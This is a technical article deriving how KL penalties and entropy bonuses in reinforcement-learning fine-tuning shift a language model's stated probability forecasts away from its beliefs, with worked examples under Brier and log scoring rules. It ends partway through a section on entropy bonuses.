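# How KL penalties and entropy bonuses shift probability forecasts in reinforcement learning

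## Beliefs, reports, scoring rules and the two penalties

Language models can forecast probabilities. A model asked whether a parliament will pass a bill by June can answer "90 percent", and after June anyone can score that answer. Developers use such scores to improve forecasts through reinforcement learning. The model generates many answers, a formula gives each one a number (the reward), and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual formula for forecasts is a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster expects to score best by stating the probability it believes. Many training recipes add other terms, such as a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from an earlier model (usually the one that training started from), and an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the answers.

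These extra terms do not depend on what happens in the world. Suppose that a model's information about an event supports a forecast of 90 percent, but the model it started from usually answers 70 percent. Training rewards accuracy but penalizes departures from the starting model's behavior. The forecast that maximizes the total reward is generally not 90 percent, and how far it is from 90 depends on the size of the penalty, the scoring rule and how consistently the starting model answered 70 percent.

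### Belief, report and policy

The *report*, q, is the probability the model states as its forecast. The *belief*, p, is the probability that best fits the information the model has extracted about a question. It is the report that would have the highest expected score if training had no penalties, so the definition doesn't require the model to have a mental life. In the example, p is 0.9 and we want to find q.

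A language model generates text one piece (a token) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same question can produce "70 percent" on one run and "90 percent" on the next. The *policy* is the model viewed as a probability distribution over the texts it may produce, and therefore over its reports. The *reference model* is the policy that the KL penalty measures distance from. The *reference spread*, s, is the standard deviation of the reference model's reports when the same question is repeated. It is small if almost every report is 70 and large if the reports vary between 50 and 90.

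There are two ways to get a forecast out of a policy, a step that *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls the readout. In the first, the model writes a number. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. The model received a yes/no question from the prediction market Polymarket with news headlines, and had to end its answer with one probability. In RLCR, a related method described in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), the model writes an answer and then a confidence number for that answer.

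In the second way, the model answers only "yes" or "no", and the probability it gives to "yes" is the forecast. That probability is part of the policy, and both penalties act on the policy, so they move the forecast directly. When the model instead writes its forecast as a number, randomness in the policy scatters the numbers it reports.

### Scoring a forecast

Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The *Brier reward* is minus the squared difference between the report q and the outcome y, −(q − y)². A report of 0.9 earns −0.01 if the event happens and −0.81 if it does not. The *log reward* is the logarithm of the probability that the report gave to what happened, so the same report earns −0.105 if the event happens and −2.303 if it does not. All logarithms from here on are natural. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), a review, credits the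 first rule to Brier in 1950 and the second to Good in 1952. Statisticians often write both rules as losses to minimise, and reinforcement learning flips the sign.

A rule is *proper* if no report has a higher expected reward than the belief itself, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower one. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the example of the zero–one loss, which scores a forecast only by whether it fell on the correct side of 50 percent. This loss is proper but not strictly proper, because with a belief of 90 percent, reports of 60 and 99 percent do just as well as a report of 90.

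The Brier reward is strictly proper. Given the belief p, its expected value is

E[reward] = −p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

= −(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

The last term does not contain q. The first is zero at q = p and negative everywhere else, so the expected reward peaks only there. Misreporting lowers the expected reward by exactly (q − p)², which *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) gives as the divergence function of the Brier score. A model with a belief of 0.9 loses 0.04 on average by reporting 0.7 and 0.01 by reporting 0.8, so halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter.

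For the log reward, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses calculus to prove the same result. The expected reward is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q), a concave function whose slope, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only at q = p. Reporting 0.7 with a belief of 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.116, about three times as much as under the Brier reward, so it takes a larger penalty to shift the report that far. A report of 0 for something that then happens gets a log reward of minus infinity, while the Brier reward never falls below −1. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) repeats an old criticism of the log rule for being unbounded in this way and for being sensitive to small changes in the forecast.

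Researchers usually check the result of training with a different number, the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort forecasts into groups of similar probability, find the gap in each group between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model forecasts about 80 percent on a hundred questions and 70 of the events happen, that group has a gap of about 0.10. Turtel and colleagues used ten groups of equal size and measured an ECE of 0.089 for their model before training and 0.043 for Polymarket's prices.

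ECE is useful as a diagnostic but makes a poor target. If half of all events happen, a forecaster who always says 50 percent has an ECE of zero, even though the forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel within a group. Sampling noise is another problem. The test set in that experiment had 1,265 questions, or about 126 per group, so the observed frequency in a group near 50 percent has a standard deviation of more than four percentage points from chance alone. Differences of one or two points in ECE may therefore be due to chance.

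ECE also doesn't show the direction of the error. *Hedging* means reporting a probability closer to 50 percent than the belief. *Inherited miscalibration* means error that comes from the reference model's own systematic error, in either direction. The two look alike in the opening example because the report of 80 percent is closer than the belief to both 50 percent and the reference model's 70 percent. If the reference model usually gave 97 percent, a pull toward it would make the forecast more extreme, which is not hedging.

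### Divergence, entropy and the full objective

*Proper local scoring rules* (2011) pairs every proper rule with a divergence, the expected cost of quoting one distribution when another is correct. For the log reward this is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, and the 0.116 above is the KL divergence of a 90/10 split from a 70/30 split. The KL penalty uses the same measure on a different object. It compares the policy with the reference model as distributions over whole texts:

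KL(policy, reference) = the sum, over all texts, of policy probability × log(policy probability ÷ reference probability).

Suppose only two reports are possible, and the reference model outputs "70 percent" in 80 percent of runs and "90 percent" in the other 20 percent. A policy that outputs each half the time has a divergence of 0.5 log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.2) = 0.22. A policy that always outputs "90 percent" has a divergence of log(1/0.2) = 1.61, and this would be infinite if the reference model never output "90 percent". A policy that always outputs "70 percent" has a divergence of log(1/0.8) = 0.22, so the penalty applies even when a policy only narrows to the reference model's most common report.

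*Entropy* measures how spread out a single distribution is. It equals minus the sum of probability × log probability. The policy that always gives one report has entropy 0. The 80/20 reference model has entropy 0.50, and the even split has 0.69, the maximum for two options. With all 101 whole percentages available, the maximum is log 101, or 4.6.

Training with both terms maximises

expected reward − β × KL(policy, reference) + α × entropy(policy),

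where β (beta) and α (alpha) are coefficients that the developer picks. The terms overlap. Written out, the KL divergence contains minus the policy's entropy, so a KL penalty with coefficient β already includes an entropy bonus of the same size, plus a payment for texts that the reference model finds likely.

### What the penalties are for

The KL penalty came to language models from work on human preferences. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to choose the best of four continuations of a text, trained a reward model to predict those choices, and then trained GPT-2 to score well on it. A reward model is reliable only on text like its training text. Elsewhere, a policy can find strings that score highly but read badly, which *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) describes as exploiting the idiosyncrasies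 of the reward function. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) mentions nonsensical text as one result, and credits Jaques and colleagues (2019) with the remedy of using a frozen copy of the initial model as an anchor.

Ziegler and colleagues wrote that the KL penalty acts as an entropy bonus, keeps the policy where the reward model is valid, and, in their style tasks, kept the text coherent and on topic. In some experiments they fixed the coefficient β. In others they raised it when the divergence exceeded a target and lowered it when the divergence fell short, by at most 2 percent per update. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) offers a more principled interpretation, arguing that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty amounts to approximate Bayesian inference with the reference model as the prior. Under this interpretation, a pull toward the reference model is expected, but that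 doesn't establish whether the reference model deserves the weight of a prior.

The entropy bonus is older. *Yahtzee* (2026), which trains an agent for the dice game, traces it to Williams and Peng in 1991 and uses it for the standard reason, to keep the policy from settling into one of the game's many mediocre strategies before it finds a better one. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues, 2018) found that in some environments a more random policy also makes the optimisation landscape smoother, which connects local optima and permits larger learning rates. *ReFoCUS* (2025), which trains a policy to select video frames, includes an ablation of the bonus. When the coefficient was 0, entropy dropped sharply early in training and the policy picked frames with unwarranted certainty. A coefficient of 0.001 was enough to prevent this.

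Some developers reduce the entropy bonus during training. The *Yahtzee* agent's coefficients decay toward a final value, and *Generalizing soft actor-critic algorithms to discrete action spaces* (2024) anneals its coefficient to zero. Once the coefficient reaches zero, the bonus no longer changes which report is best.

### Who still uses them

Use of the KL penalty now varies widely. *Sparsity Curse* (June 2026) describes it as a common addition when an objective verifier supplies the reward. *GRPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation for a training tool in its TRL library, describes leaving it out as common practice. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each question and compares their rewards with the group's average. Its original formulation included a KL term.

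*DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance Seed and Tsinghua University for training long mathematical reasoning, makes the clearest case for dropping the KL term. It argues that the policy has to move a long way from the initial model to learn such reasoning, so restricting that distance serves no purpose. It also argues that replacing the reward model with an automatic check of the final answer removes much of what a policy could exploit. *UloRL* (2025) follows it in removing the term. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a KL term on tasks whose answers a program can verify, but not in its main runs on other tasks. Another reason to drop the term is that the trainer need not load a reference model when β is zero.

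Hugging Face's *Paper Index* lists settings for reproducing published recipes, and verl's *Config Explanation* gives the defaults of another open training library. Together with the forecasting runs they give this picture:

| Recipe or library | KL coefficient β |
| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.001 |
| INTELLECT-2 | 0.001 |
| Forecasting runs of Turtel and colleagues | 0.005 at the start |
| *DAPO* | 0 |
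| Dr. GRPO, GSPO, GMPO, Lite PPO | 0 |
| TRL default | 0 |
| verl default | penalty off; 0.001 if switched on |

A comment on the verl default recommends turning the penalty on for GRPO, so the defaults alone do not show what people run. In the forecasting row, Turtel and colleagues describe resetting the reference model to the current policy at the start of each outer iteration of GRPO. That kind of penalty limits how fast the policy changes but does much less to limit how far it ends up from where it began.

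The entropy bonus has also become less common. verl once listed a default coefficient of 0.001, but the default is now 0. *DAPO* also observed entropy collapse, but dealt with it by loosening the limit on how much one update may raise a token's probability, from the usual 20 percent to 28 percent. Under the usual limit, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, so rare choices stay rare. Skywork-OR1, another recipe in Hugging Face's list, keeps the bonus and adjusts α automatically, raising it when entropy falls to a target level.

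One reason for the retreat is that a constant α is hard to set. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) cites experiments from 2025 in which small coefficients barely controlled entropy, a large one made it grow rapidly, and one that held it steady gave results no better than the baselines. Turtel and colleagues kept an entropy bonus of 0.001 alongside the KL penalty in their forecasting runs. Most of the evidence against the two terms comes from mathematics, where a correct answer is always rewarded. A well-judged forecast of 90 percent scores poorly one time in ten, so results from mathematics may not carry over to forecasting.

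### Why a proper reward does not settle the matter

Properness concerns the expected reward of a report, but training can maximise something else even before any penalty is added. Standard GRPO divides each answer's advantage over the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the belief is 80 percent and the group contains two reports, 80 and 90 percent. The Brier reward for 90 is 0.03 higher if the event happens, and the reward for 80 is 0.17 higher if it does not. Weighted by probability, these differences are 0.024 and 0.034, so the truthful report has the higher expected reward. But in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation makes every difference the same size, so training favours 90, which scores higher 80 percent of the time.

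Turtel and colleagues saw roughly this. Under standard GRPO, without extra safeguards, 39.3 percent of the forecasts were below 10 percent or above 90 percent, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. When they removed the division and kept the same Brier reward and penalties, the share was 7.9 percent. Extreme forecasts are sometimes right, but one of the forecasts of exactly 0 was for whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, which was unlikely but possible.

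The penalties change the objective itself, even though the scoring rule remains strictly proper. In the earlier example, the reference model reports 70 in 80 percent of runs and 90 in the rest. If the belief is 0.9, a policy that always reports 90 has an expected Brier reward of −0.09, against −0.122 for the reference model, a gain of 0.032. Its KL divergence from the reference model is 1.61. At β = 0.005 the penalty is 0.008, so the gain easily exceeds it. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.161, and the policy would do better by matching the reference model. The two policies tie near β = 0.02.

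A smaller β does not restore the guarantee that the truthful report is best, because the scoring rule is flat at its maximum. If we simplify the penalty to a smooth function g(q) of the report alone, added to the reward, the total is −(q − p)² + g(q), plus a constant. At q = p the first term has zero slope, so the total has the same slope as g. Moving the report one percentage point off the belief lowers the Brier reward by 0.0001, and moving it a tenth of a point lowers the reward by a hundredth of that, while the reduction in the penalty shrinks only in proportion to the distance. Some small move therefore always raises the total unless g is flat at the belief. For the truthful report to be best whatever the belief, g would have to be flat everywhere, which has the same effect as no penalty.

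## The best report under a KL penalty to a fixed reference model

The comparison in the previous section covered only two policies, one that always reports 90 percent and one that copies the reference model. A policy can also mix the two reports in any proportion, and under a KL penalty the best policy is a mixture. An exact formula for this mixture gives the size and direction of the shift, assuming the reference model stays the same throughout training.

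### The general optimum

Take a single question. Let π(x) be the probability that the policy gives to a text x, π₀(x) the probability that the reference model gives to it, and R(x) the expected reward for writing it. Training maximises the sum, over all texts, of

π(x) × [R(x) − β log(π(x)/π₀(x))].

The policy that does best is

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(R(x)/β) ÷ Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. This operation is known as exponential tilting. Each text keeps its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and a smaller β makes the factor grow faster.

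The proof is short. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, do it by substitution. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives

R(x) = β log(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β log Z.

If we put this in place of R(x) in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel, and the objective becomes

β log Z − β × KL(π, π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only maximum. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, reach the same formula by adding a Lagrange multiplier to make the probabilities sum to 1, setting the derivative for each text to zero, and solving for π(x).

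(Anyone looking the formula up should check the symbols. Cohen and colleagues call the coefficient τ, and Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, write it as 1/β, so their large β is a weak penalty.)

Often the easiest way to use the result is to compare two texts, because Z then drops out:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp((R(a) − R(b))/β).

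In the earlier example, the reference model reports 70 in 80 percent of runs and 90 in the rest, and the belief is 0.9. The expected Brier reward is 0.04 higher for a report of 90 than for a report of 70. The reference odds of 90 against 70 are 1 to 4, and the best policy under the penalty multiplies them by exp(0.04/β). At β = 0.005 the multiplier is about 3,000, and the best policy reports 90 in 99.9 percent of runs. At β = 0.1 the multiplier is 1.5, and the best policy reports 90 in 27 percent of runs. At β = 0.02, roughly where the two simple policies tied, it reports 90 in 65 percent of runs. Its reward minus penalty is then −0.114, compared with −0.122 for each of the simple policies.

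As β grows, the policy approaches the reference model, and as β shrinks, it concentrates on the text with the highest reward. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this concentration distribution collapse and treat it as a defect, because a language model that generates only its single best text has lost its variety. A developer would want collapse in a forecast, because the best report is a single number, the model's belief, and variation around it only lowers the score.

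R(x) is an expected reward, although training uses only the reward for the outcome that occurred. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) treats an observed reward as a mean plus noise that averages to zero, and only the mean enters the optimum. The Brier reward fits this description. For a report of 90 percent with a belief of 0.9, the average reward of −0.09 goes in the exponent, whatever the outcome. Using the average assumes that the policy cannot memorise outcomes. A model that trains many times on the same few questions can learn what happened in each, and its belief about each then goes to 0 or 1.

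Training code also does not always optimise the stated objective. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence can still produce biased gradients, depending on how the code uses it, and that this can make training unstable or cause it to collapse. A run with biased gradients may not move towards π*.

### The Brier reward as a bell curve

The cited papers prove the general result for any reward. The rest of this section derives forecasting formulas from it by using a scoring rule as the reward and assuming a shape for the distribution of the reference model's reports.

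The expected Brier reward is −(q − p)² − p(1 − p). The last term is the same for every report, and a constant added to the reward changes nothing, since it multiplies every text by the same factor and Z removes it. That leaves

π*(q) ∝ π₀(q) × exp(−(q − p)²/β),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The second factor is a bell curve with its peak at the belief. A normal curve with variance v has the form exp(−(q − p)²/(2v)), so the variance here is β/2.

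The width of this curve, √(β/2), measures how far a report must be from the belief before the reward substantially reduces its weight. It is 2.2 percentage points at β = 0.001, 5 points at β = 0.005 and 14 points at β = 0.04. At β = 0.005, a report 5 points from the belief keeps 61 percent of the weight it would have at the belief, a report 10 points away keeps 14 percent, and a report 20 points away keeps 0.03 percent. The scoring rule therefore has little effect within a few points of the belief, where the reference model's probabilities largely determine which number is reported.

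### Reasoning before the report

Forecasting models usually write some reasoning before their probability, and the KL penalty applies to both. In the simplest case, though, a long chain of thought doesn't add to the penalty or strengthen the pull toward the reference model.

Split each text into reasoning c and a final report q. Suppose that the belief is the same whatever the reasoning text, so that the expected reward depends only on q. The optimum for whole texts is then

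π*(c, q) ∝ π₀(c, q) × exp(−(q − p)²/β).

To get the probability of reporting q, we add up the probabilities of all the reasoning texts that end in q. The bell curve factor is the same for all of them, so it comes outside the sum. The remaining sum is π₀(q), the total probability that the reference model reports q, so we get the same formula as before.

Dividing one formula by the other shows that the optimal policy has the same distribution of reasoning *given* the report as the reference model. The KL divergence between whole texts is the divergence between reports plus the average divergence between the reasoning texts behind each report, and the second part is zero at the optimum. A thousand tokens of reasoning therefore add no more to the KL penalty than ten, as long as the policy keeps the reference model's distribution of reasoning for each report.

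Training can still change the reasoning. Cohen and colleagues derive the tilt for individual tokens. At each step, the optimum multiplies a token's reference probability by the average of exp(reward/β) over the reference model's possible continuations. Suppose that in the 80/20 example the reference model reports 70 whenever it starts from historical base rates and 90 whenever it starts from the latest news. The opening then determines the final number, so the whole shift takes place in the opening. At β = 0.02, the policy starts from the news in 65 percent of runs instead of 20 percent, while the probabilities of the final number's tokens, given the opening, don't change.

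The calculation changes if different reasoning texts lead to different beliefs. One run might recall a relevant fact that another run misses. Write p(c) for the belief after reasoning c. The expected Brier reward is now −(q − p(c))² − p(c)(1 − p(c)), and the last term is no longer a constant, so it stays in the formula:

π*(c, q) ∝ π₀(c, q) × exp(−(q − p(c))²/β) × exp(−p(c)(1 − p(c))/β).

Each line of reasoning gets its own bell curve, and the distribution of reports is a mixture of these products. The new factor favours reasoning that ends in a belief far from 50 percent. If one text supports a belief of 0.6 and another a belief of 0.9, the expected reward for a truthful report is −0.24 after the first and −0.09 after the second. At β = 0.04, this multiplies the odds of the second text by about 43, which is desirable if that text contains real evidence. Confident wording alone does not produce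 this increase, because p(c) is the probability that fits the information, even if the text asserts a different one. The formula treats p(c) as fixed while the policy changes, which is reasonable for a text that records something the model looked up, but less so for a text that the policy could learn to write for any question.

Such variation is unavoidable when the model chooses the claim it forecasts. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the model states its confidence in its own answer, so its belief depends on which answer it gives. If the only reward were a Brier score on that confidence, the extra factor would favour an answer that is almost certainly wrong (a belief of 0.05 gives an expected score of −0.05) over one that is probably right (a belief of 0.6 gives −0.24). Such a model needs a separate reward for correct answers. When someone else sets the question, the belief usually depends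 much less on the text, and the rest of this section treats it as constant.

### The pull weight

To get a number out of the formula we need a shape for the reference model's reports. The easiest is another bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation s (the reference spread). Multiplying the two curves adds their exponents:

−(q − m)²/(2s²) − (q − p)²/β.

The sum is again quadratic in q, so the result is a third bell curve. Its peak, which is also its mean, is where the slope is zero:

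(m − q)/s² + 2(p − q)/β = 0.

Solving for q gives

mean report = p + w(m − p), with w = β/(β + 2s²).

This w is the *pull weight*, the fraction of the distance from the belief to the reference model's average report that the penalty moves the policy's average report. At w = 0 the policy's average report equals the belief, and at w = 1 it equals the reference model's average. The pull weight is 1/2 when β = 2s².

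In the opening example, the belief is 0.90 and the reference model's reports average 0.70. If s is 0.10, the reference model reports between 0.60 and 0.80 in about two thirds of runs, and 2s² is 0.02. At β = 0.001, the pull weight is 0.001/0.021, or about 0.05, and the mean report is 0.89. At β = 0.005, the pull weight is 0.20 and the mean report is 0.86. At β = 0.04, the pull weight is 0.67 and the mean report is 0.77. The table adds two reference models whose reports vary less from run to run.

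| Reference spread s | β = 0.001 | β = 0.005 | β = 0.04 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | w = 0.05, mean 0.89 | w = 0.20, mean 0.86 | w = 0.67, mean 0.77 |
| 0.05 | w = 0.17, mean 0.87 | w = 0.50, mean 0.80 | w = 0.89, mean 0.72 |
| 0.02 | w = 0.56, mean 0.79 | w = 0.86, mean 0.73 | w = 0.98, mean 0.70 |

These figures ignore the limits at 0 and 1. This makes almost no difference in the top row, where cutting the curve off at 1 lowers the mean by less than a tenth of a point even at β = 0.04. It would matter more for beliefs of 98 or 99 percent.

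The spread s matters as much as the coefficient β. When s = 0.02, the DeepSeek-R1 recipe's coefficient of 0.001 pulls the average report more than halfway to the reference model. Cutting s to a fifth has nearly the same effect on w as multiplying β by 25, because the formula uses s². So a developer cannot tell from β alone whether a penalty is weak, but can easily estimate s by asking the reference model the same question a few dozen times before training.

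The spread s measures how consistent the reference model's reports are across runs on one question, not how accurate they are. A reference model that reports 70 percent on every run pulls the best report strongly toward 70 percent, even if that is a bad forecast. The spread also doesn't measure how much reports vary between questions, since a reference model can give 5 percent on one question and 95 percent on the next and have a tiny s on both.

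The penalty also leaves some scatter in the reports. The third bell curve has variance w × s², so at s = 0.10 and β = 0.005 the policy's reports have a standard deviation of 0.045 around their mean of 0.86. The average Brier loss is higher than it would be if the policy always reported the belief. The increase is the squared shift plus this variance, 0.0016 + 0.0020, so more than half of it comes from scatter. Averaging the reports from many runs would remove the scatter but not the shift.

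The bottom row depends heavily on the assumption that the reference model's reports follow a normal curve. If they do and s is 0.02, a report of 90 is ten standard deviations from the average, so the reference model practically never gives it. Language models may well have fatter tails. Suppose that the reference model follows the narrow curve around 70 in 99 percent of runs but reports 90 in the remaining 1 percent. Moving all the probability to 90 then incurs a penalty of β × log 100, which is 0.0046 at β = 0.001, and raises the Brier reward by about 0.04. The best policy therefore reports 90 practically every time, and the pull weight of 0.56 no longer applies. At β = 0.005 the policy still reports 90 in about nine runs out of ten. The narrow peak around 70 becomes as likely as 90 at a β of about 0.008. At β = 0.04 the peak accounts for 97 percent of runs, which lowers the mean report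 to 71.

So what matters most is how often the reference model gives reports near the belief, and the standard deviation is only a rough guide to that. For small β there is a more general rule, which holds for any smooth reference distribution. The reward's bell curve is then so narrow that the logarithm of π₀ is almost a straight line across it. Multiplying a bell curve by such a line in the exponent moves its peak without changing its width, and the shift comes out as

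mean report − p ≈ (β/2) × slope of log π₀ at p.

In the case above with s = 0.10, the slope at 0.90 is −0.20/0.01 = −20. The rule gives a shift of one point at β = 0.001, which is about right, and five points at β = 0.005, where the exact answer is four. The rule also covers reference models with several peaks. If there is a small peak at 0.95, the slope at a belief of 0.90 may be positive, and a weak penalty then moves the report up, even if the reference model's average is far below 0.90.

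### The log reward

Under the log reward, the expected reward for a report q is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q). Dividing by β and taking the exponential turns the logarithms into powers:

exp(R/β) = q^(p/β) × (1 − q)^((1 − p)/β).

A reference distribution that combines neatly with this is the Beta distribution, a standard family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. Its density is proportional to q^(nm − 1) × (1 − q)^(n(1 − m) − 1), where m is the mean and n, the concentration, is larger for narrower curves. Multiplying adds the powers, so the best policy's reports follow a Beta distribution too. Its concentration is n + 1/β, and its mean is

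mean report = (p + βnm)/(1 + βn).

This result is exact, and we don't have to ignore the interval's limits, because a Beta distribution always stays within them. The pull weight is βn/(1 + βn), or equivalently β/(β + 1/n), which has the same form as the Brier result with 1/n in place of 2s².

To compare the two rewards, we need a Beta distribution with the same mean and spread as before, 0.70 and 0.10. Its variance is m(1 − m)/(n + 1), so n = 20 and 1/n = 0.05. The Brier formula has 0.02 in place of 1/n.

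| β | Brier reward: w, mean report | Log reward: w, mean report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.05, 0.89 | 0.02, 0.90 |
| 0.005 | 0.20, 0.86 | 0.09, 0.88 |
| 0.04 | 0.67, 0.77 | 0.44, 0.81 |

The two columns assume slightly different shapes for the reference distribution, but this accounts for little of the gap. Giving the Brier reward the Beta-shaped reference would change its mean reports by about a point at most. With a spread of 0.02, n is 524, and at β = 0.001 the pull weight is 0.34 for the log reward and 0.56 for the Brier reward.

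At the same β, the log reward always has the smaller pull weight in these formulas. By the variance formula, 1/n is slightly more than s²/(m(1 − m)). Since m(1 − m) is at most 1/4, 1/n is always more than 4s², which is twice the Brier value of 2s². The ratio of 1/n to 2s² is largest for reference models that give extreme forecasts. At m = 0.95, it is more than ten.

However, this is partly a matter of units. The optimum depends on the size of β relative to the reward, so multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. In the example with n = 20, a developer who multiplied the Brier reward by 2.5 would get exactly the log reward's pull weights. Rescaling cannot reproduce the behaviour near 0 and 1, where the log reward becomes steep and the Brier reward does not.

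### Inherited miscalibration

In both cases the average report differs from the belief by w(m − p). If the reference model's average report m equals the belief p, the penalty doesn't shift the average, however large it is. Otherwise the average moves toward m, and whether this looks like hedging depends on which side of the belief m is on.

The gap m − p can have two different causes. The reference model may be miscalibrated, or it may simply know less than the trained model does. To separate them, take all the questions on which the reference model's average report is m, and let f be the share of those events that happen. Then

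w(m − p) = w(m − f) + w(f − p).

The first part, w(m − f), is *inherited miscalibration*. It is proportional to the pull weight and is zero if the reference model is calibrated. The second part comes from detail the reference model lacks.

Suppose an overconfident reference model averages 95 percent on questions where only 80 percent of the events happen, and the trained model's belief on one of these questions is 80 percent. At a pull weight of 0.2, the trained model's mean report is 83 percent, so the penalty has moved the forecast away from 50 percent. A reference model that hedges moves the forecast toward 50 percent. If it averages 70 percent where 90 percent of the events happen, the same pull weight turns a belief of 90 percent into a mean report of 86 percent. The penalty can therefore cause either overconfidence or hedging, depending on the reference model, and someone who looked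 at only one reference model might miss this.

A KL penalty can cause miscalibration even when the reference model is calibrated. Suppose the reference model reports 70 percent on a large set of questions, and 70 percent of the events happen. Training teaches the policy to tell these questions apart, so that it holds calibrated beliefs of 0.90 on half of them and 0.50 on the other half. At a pull weight of 0.2, the mean reports are 0.86 and 0.54. Both have moved toward 0.70, the reference model's coarser forecast. This is not hedging either, because the second has moved away from 50 percent. Leaving aside the scatter, both groups are off by 4 points, so the expected calibration error is 0.04, compared with zero for the reference model. The error comes from mixing a detailed forecast with a coarse one, although each was calibrated on its own.

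On many questions, the shift includes both inherited miscalibration and missing detail. For example, the reference model's forecasts might average 70 percent on a group of questions where 80 percent of the events happen. If the belief on one of these questions is 0.90 and the pull weight is 0.2, the total shift is −0.04, with half coming from each source. Recalibrating the reference model before training would remove only the half due to miscalibration.

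The closest published precedent concerns preferences rather than forecasts. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies policies that ought to produce different responses in proportion to how many people prefer them. It shows that the reference model passes its bias on through the KL penalty even when the reward is an oracle that represents human preferences perfectly. Replacing the KL divergence with another member of a broad family, the f-divergences, doesn't remove the bias. Similarly, a strictly proper scoring rule is a correct reward for forecasts, but the optimal report under a KL penalty is still biased.

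In their setting, the quantity of interest is the probability of a response, and the tilt multiplies odds. At β = 1, a reward that favours one of two responses 70 to 30 and a reference model that favours it 80 to 20 combine to about 90 to 10, which is more extreme than either. When the model instead writes its forecast as a number, and the reference distribution is one of the two shapes above, the mean report always lies between the belief and the reference model's average.

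The other difference is the effect of early stopping. Xiao and colleagues say that it somewhat reduces the bias they study but cannot eliminate it, because the target itself is biased. For written forecasts, early stopping would usually make the shift worse. Training normally starts at the reference model, and the optimum lies between the reference model and the belief, so stopping early tends to leave the reports even closer to the reference model than the optimum is.

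Nguyen and colleagues study token-level scores for training reasoning models. They title their appendix on the optimum "KL regularization creates a finite target, not a correct one", meaning that the target can be wrong because the score itself may be wrong. In forecasting the score is correct, but the reference model alone is enough to move the target. They add that if the reference model is refreshed during training, the formula describes only the target of each update.

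### Reference models that use round numbers

Now suppose the reference model reports only multiples of ten. The tilt multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, so any report with zero probability stays at zero, and the best policy also reports only multiples of ten. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* that a policy that ever reported any other number would have an objective of minus infinity.

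If the belief is 87% and the reference model reports 80% and 90% equally often, the expected Brier reward is higher for 90% by 0.07² − 0.03² = 0.004. The best policy then reports 90% in 52% of runs at β = 0.04, in 69% at β = 0.005, and in 98% at β = 0.001. As β falls toward zero, the probability of reporting 90% approaches 1, because 90% is the available report nearest to the belief, though it is still 3 points away. Of the three values of β, 0.005 brings the mean report closest to the belief, at 86.9%, but this is a coincidence of the numbers chosen, and no run reports 87%.

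A real language model gives every token some positive probability, so 87 is rare rather than impossible. This makes little difference at ordinary KL coefficients. Suppose the reference model reports 90 a thousand times as often as 87. Moving from 90 to 87 gains 0.0009 in expected Brier reward, so at β = 0.001 the tilt multiplies the odds of 87 against 90 by exp(0.9), or about 2.5. The policy still reports 90 about 400 times as often. It would report 87 more often than 90 only if β were below 0.00013.

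Most of this rounding does little harm. If beliefs are spread evenly between 85 and 95 percent and the policy reports 90 for all of them, then 90 percent of the events happen, and the group adds nothing to the expected calibration error. The Brier reward falls by an average of 0.0008. Rounding does more harm at the ends of the scale. For example, beliefs spread evenly between 95 and 100 percent all become reports of 100, but only about 97.5 percent of the events happen.

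The scoring rule also matters more there. Suppose the belief is 0.04 and the reference model reports 0 and 10 percent equally often. Under the Brier reward with β = 0.001, the best policy reports 0, the closer number, in 88 percent of runs. Under the log reward, a report of 0 has an expected reward of minus infinity if the event has any chance of happening. The tilt therefore multiplies the probability of that report by zero, and the best policy always reports 10 percent.

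## The best report under an entropy bonus

An entropy bonus has the same effect as a KL penalty toward a reference model that gives every possible report the same probability. The formulas from the previous section therefore still apply, with a uniform distribution in place of the reference model's.

### A KL penalty to a uniform distribution

Suppose there are N possible reports, and let u be the uniform distribution, which gives each of them probability 1/N. The divergence of the policy from u is

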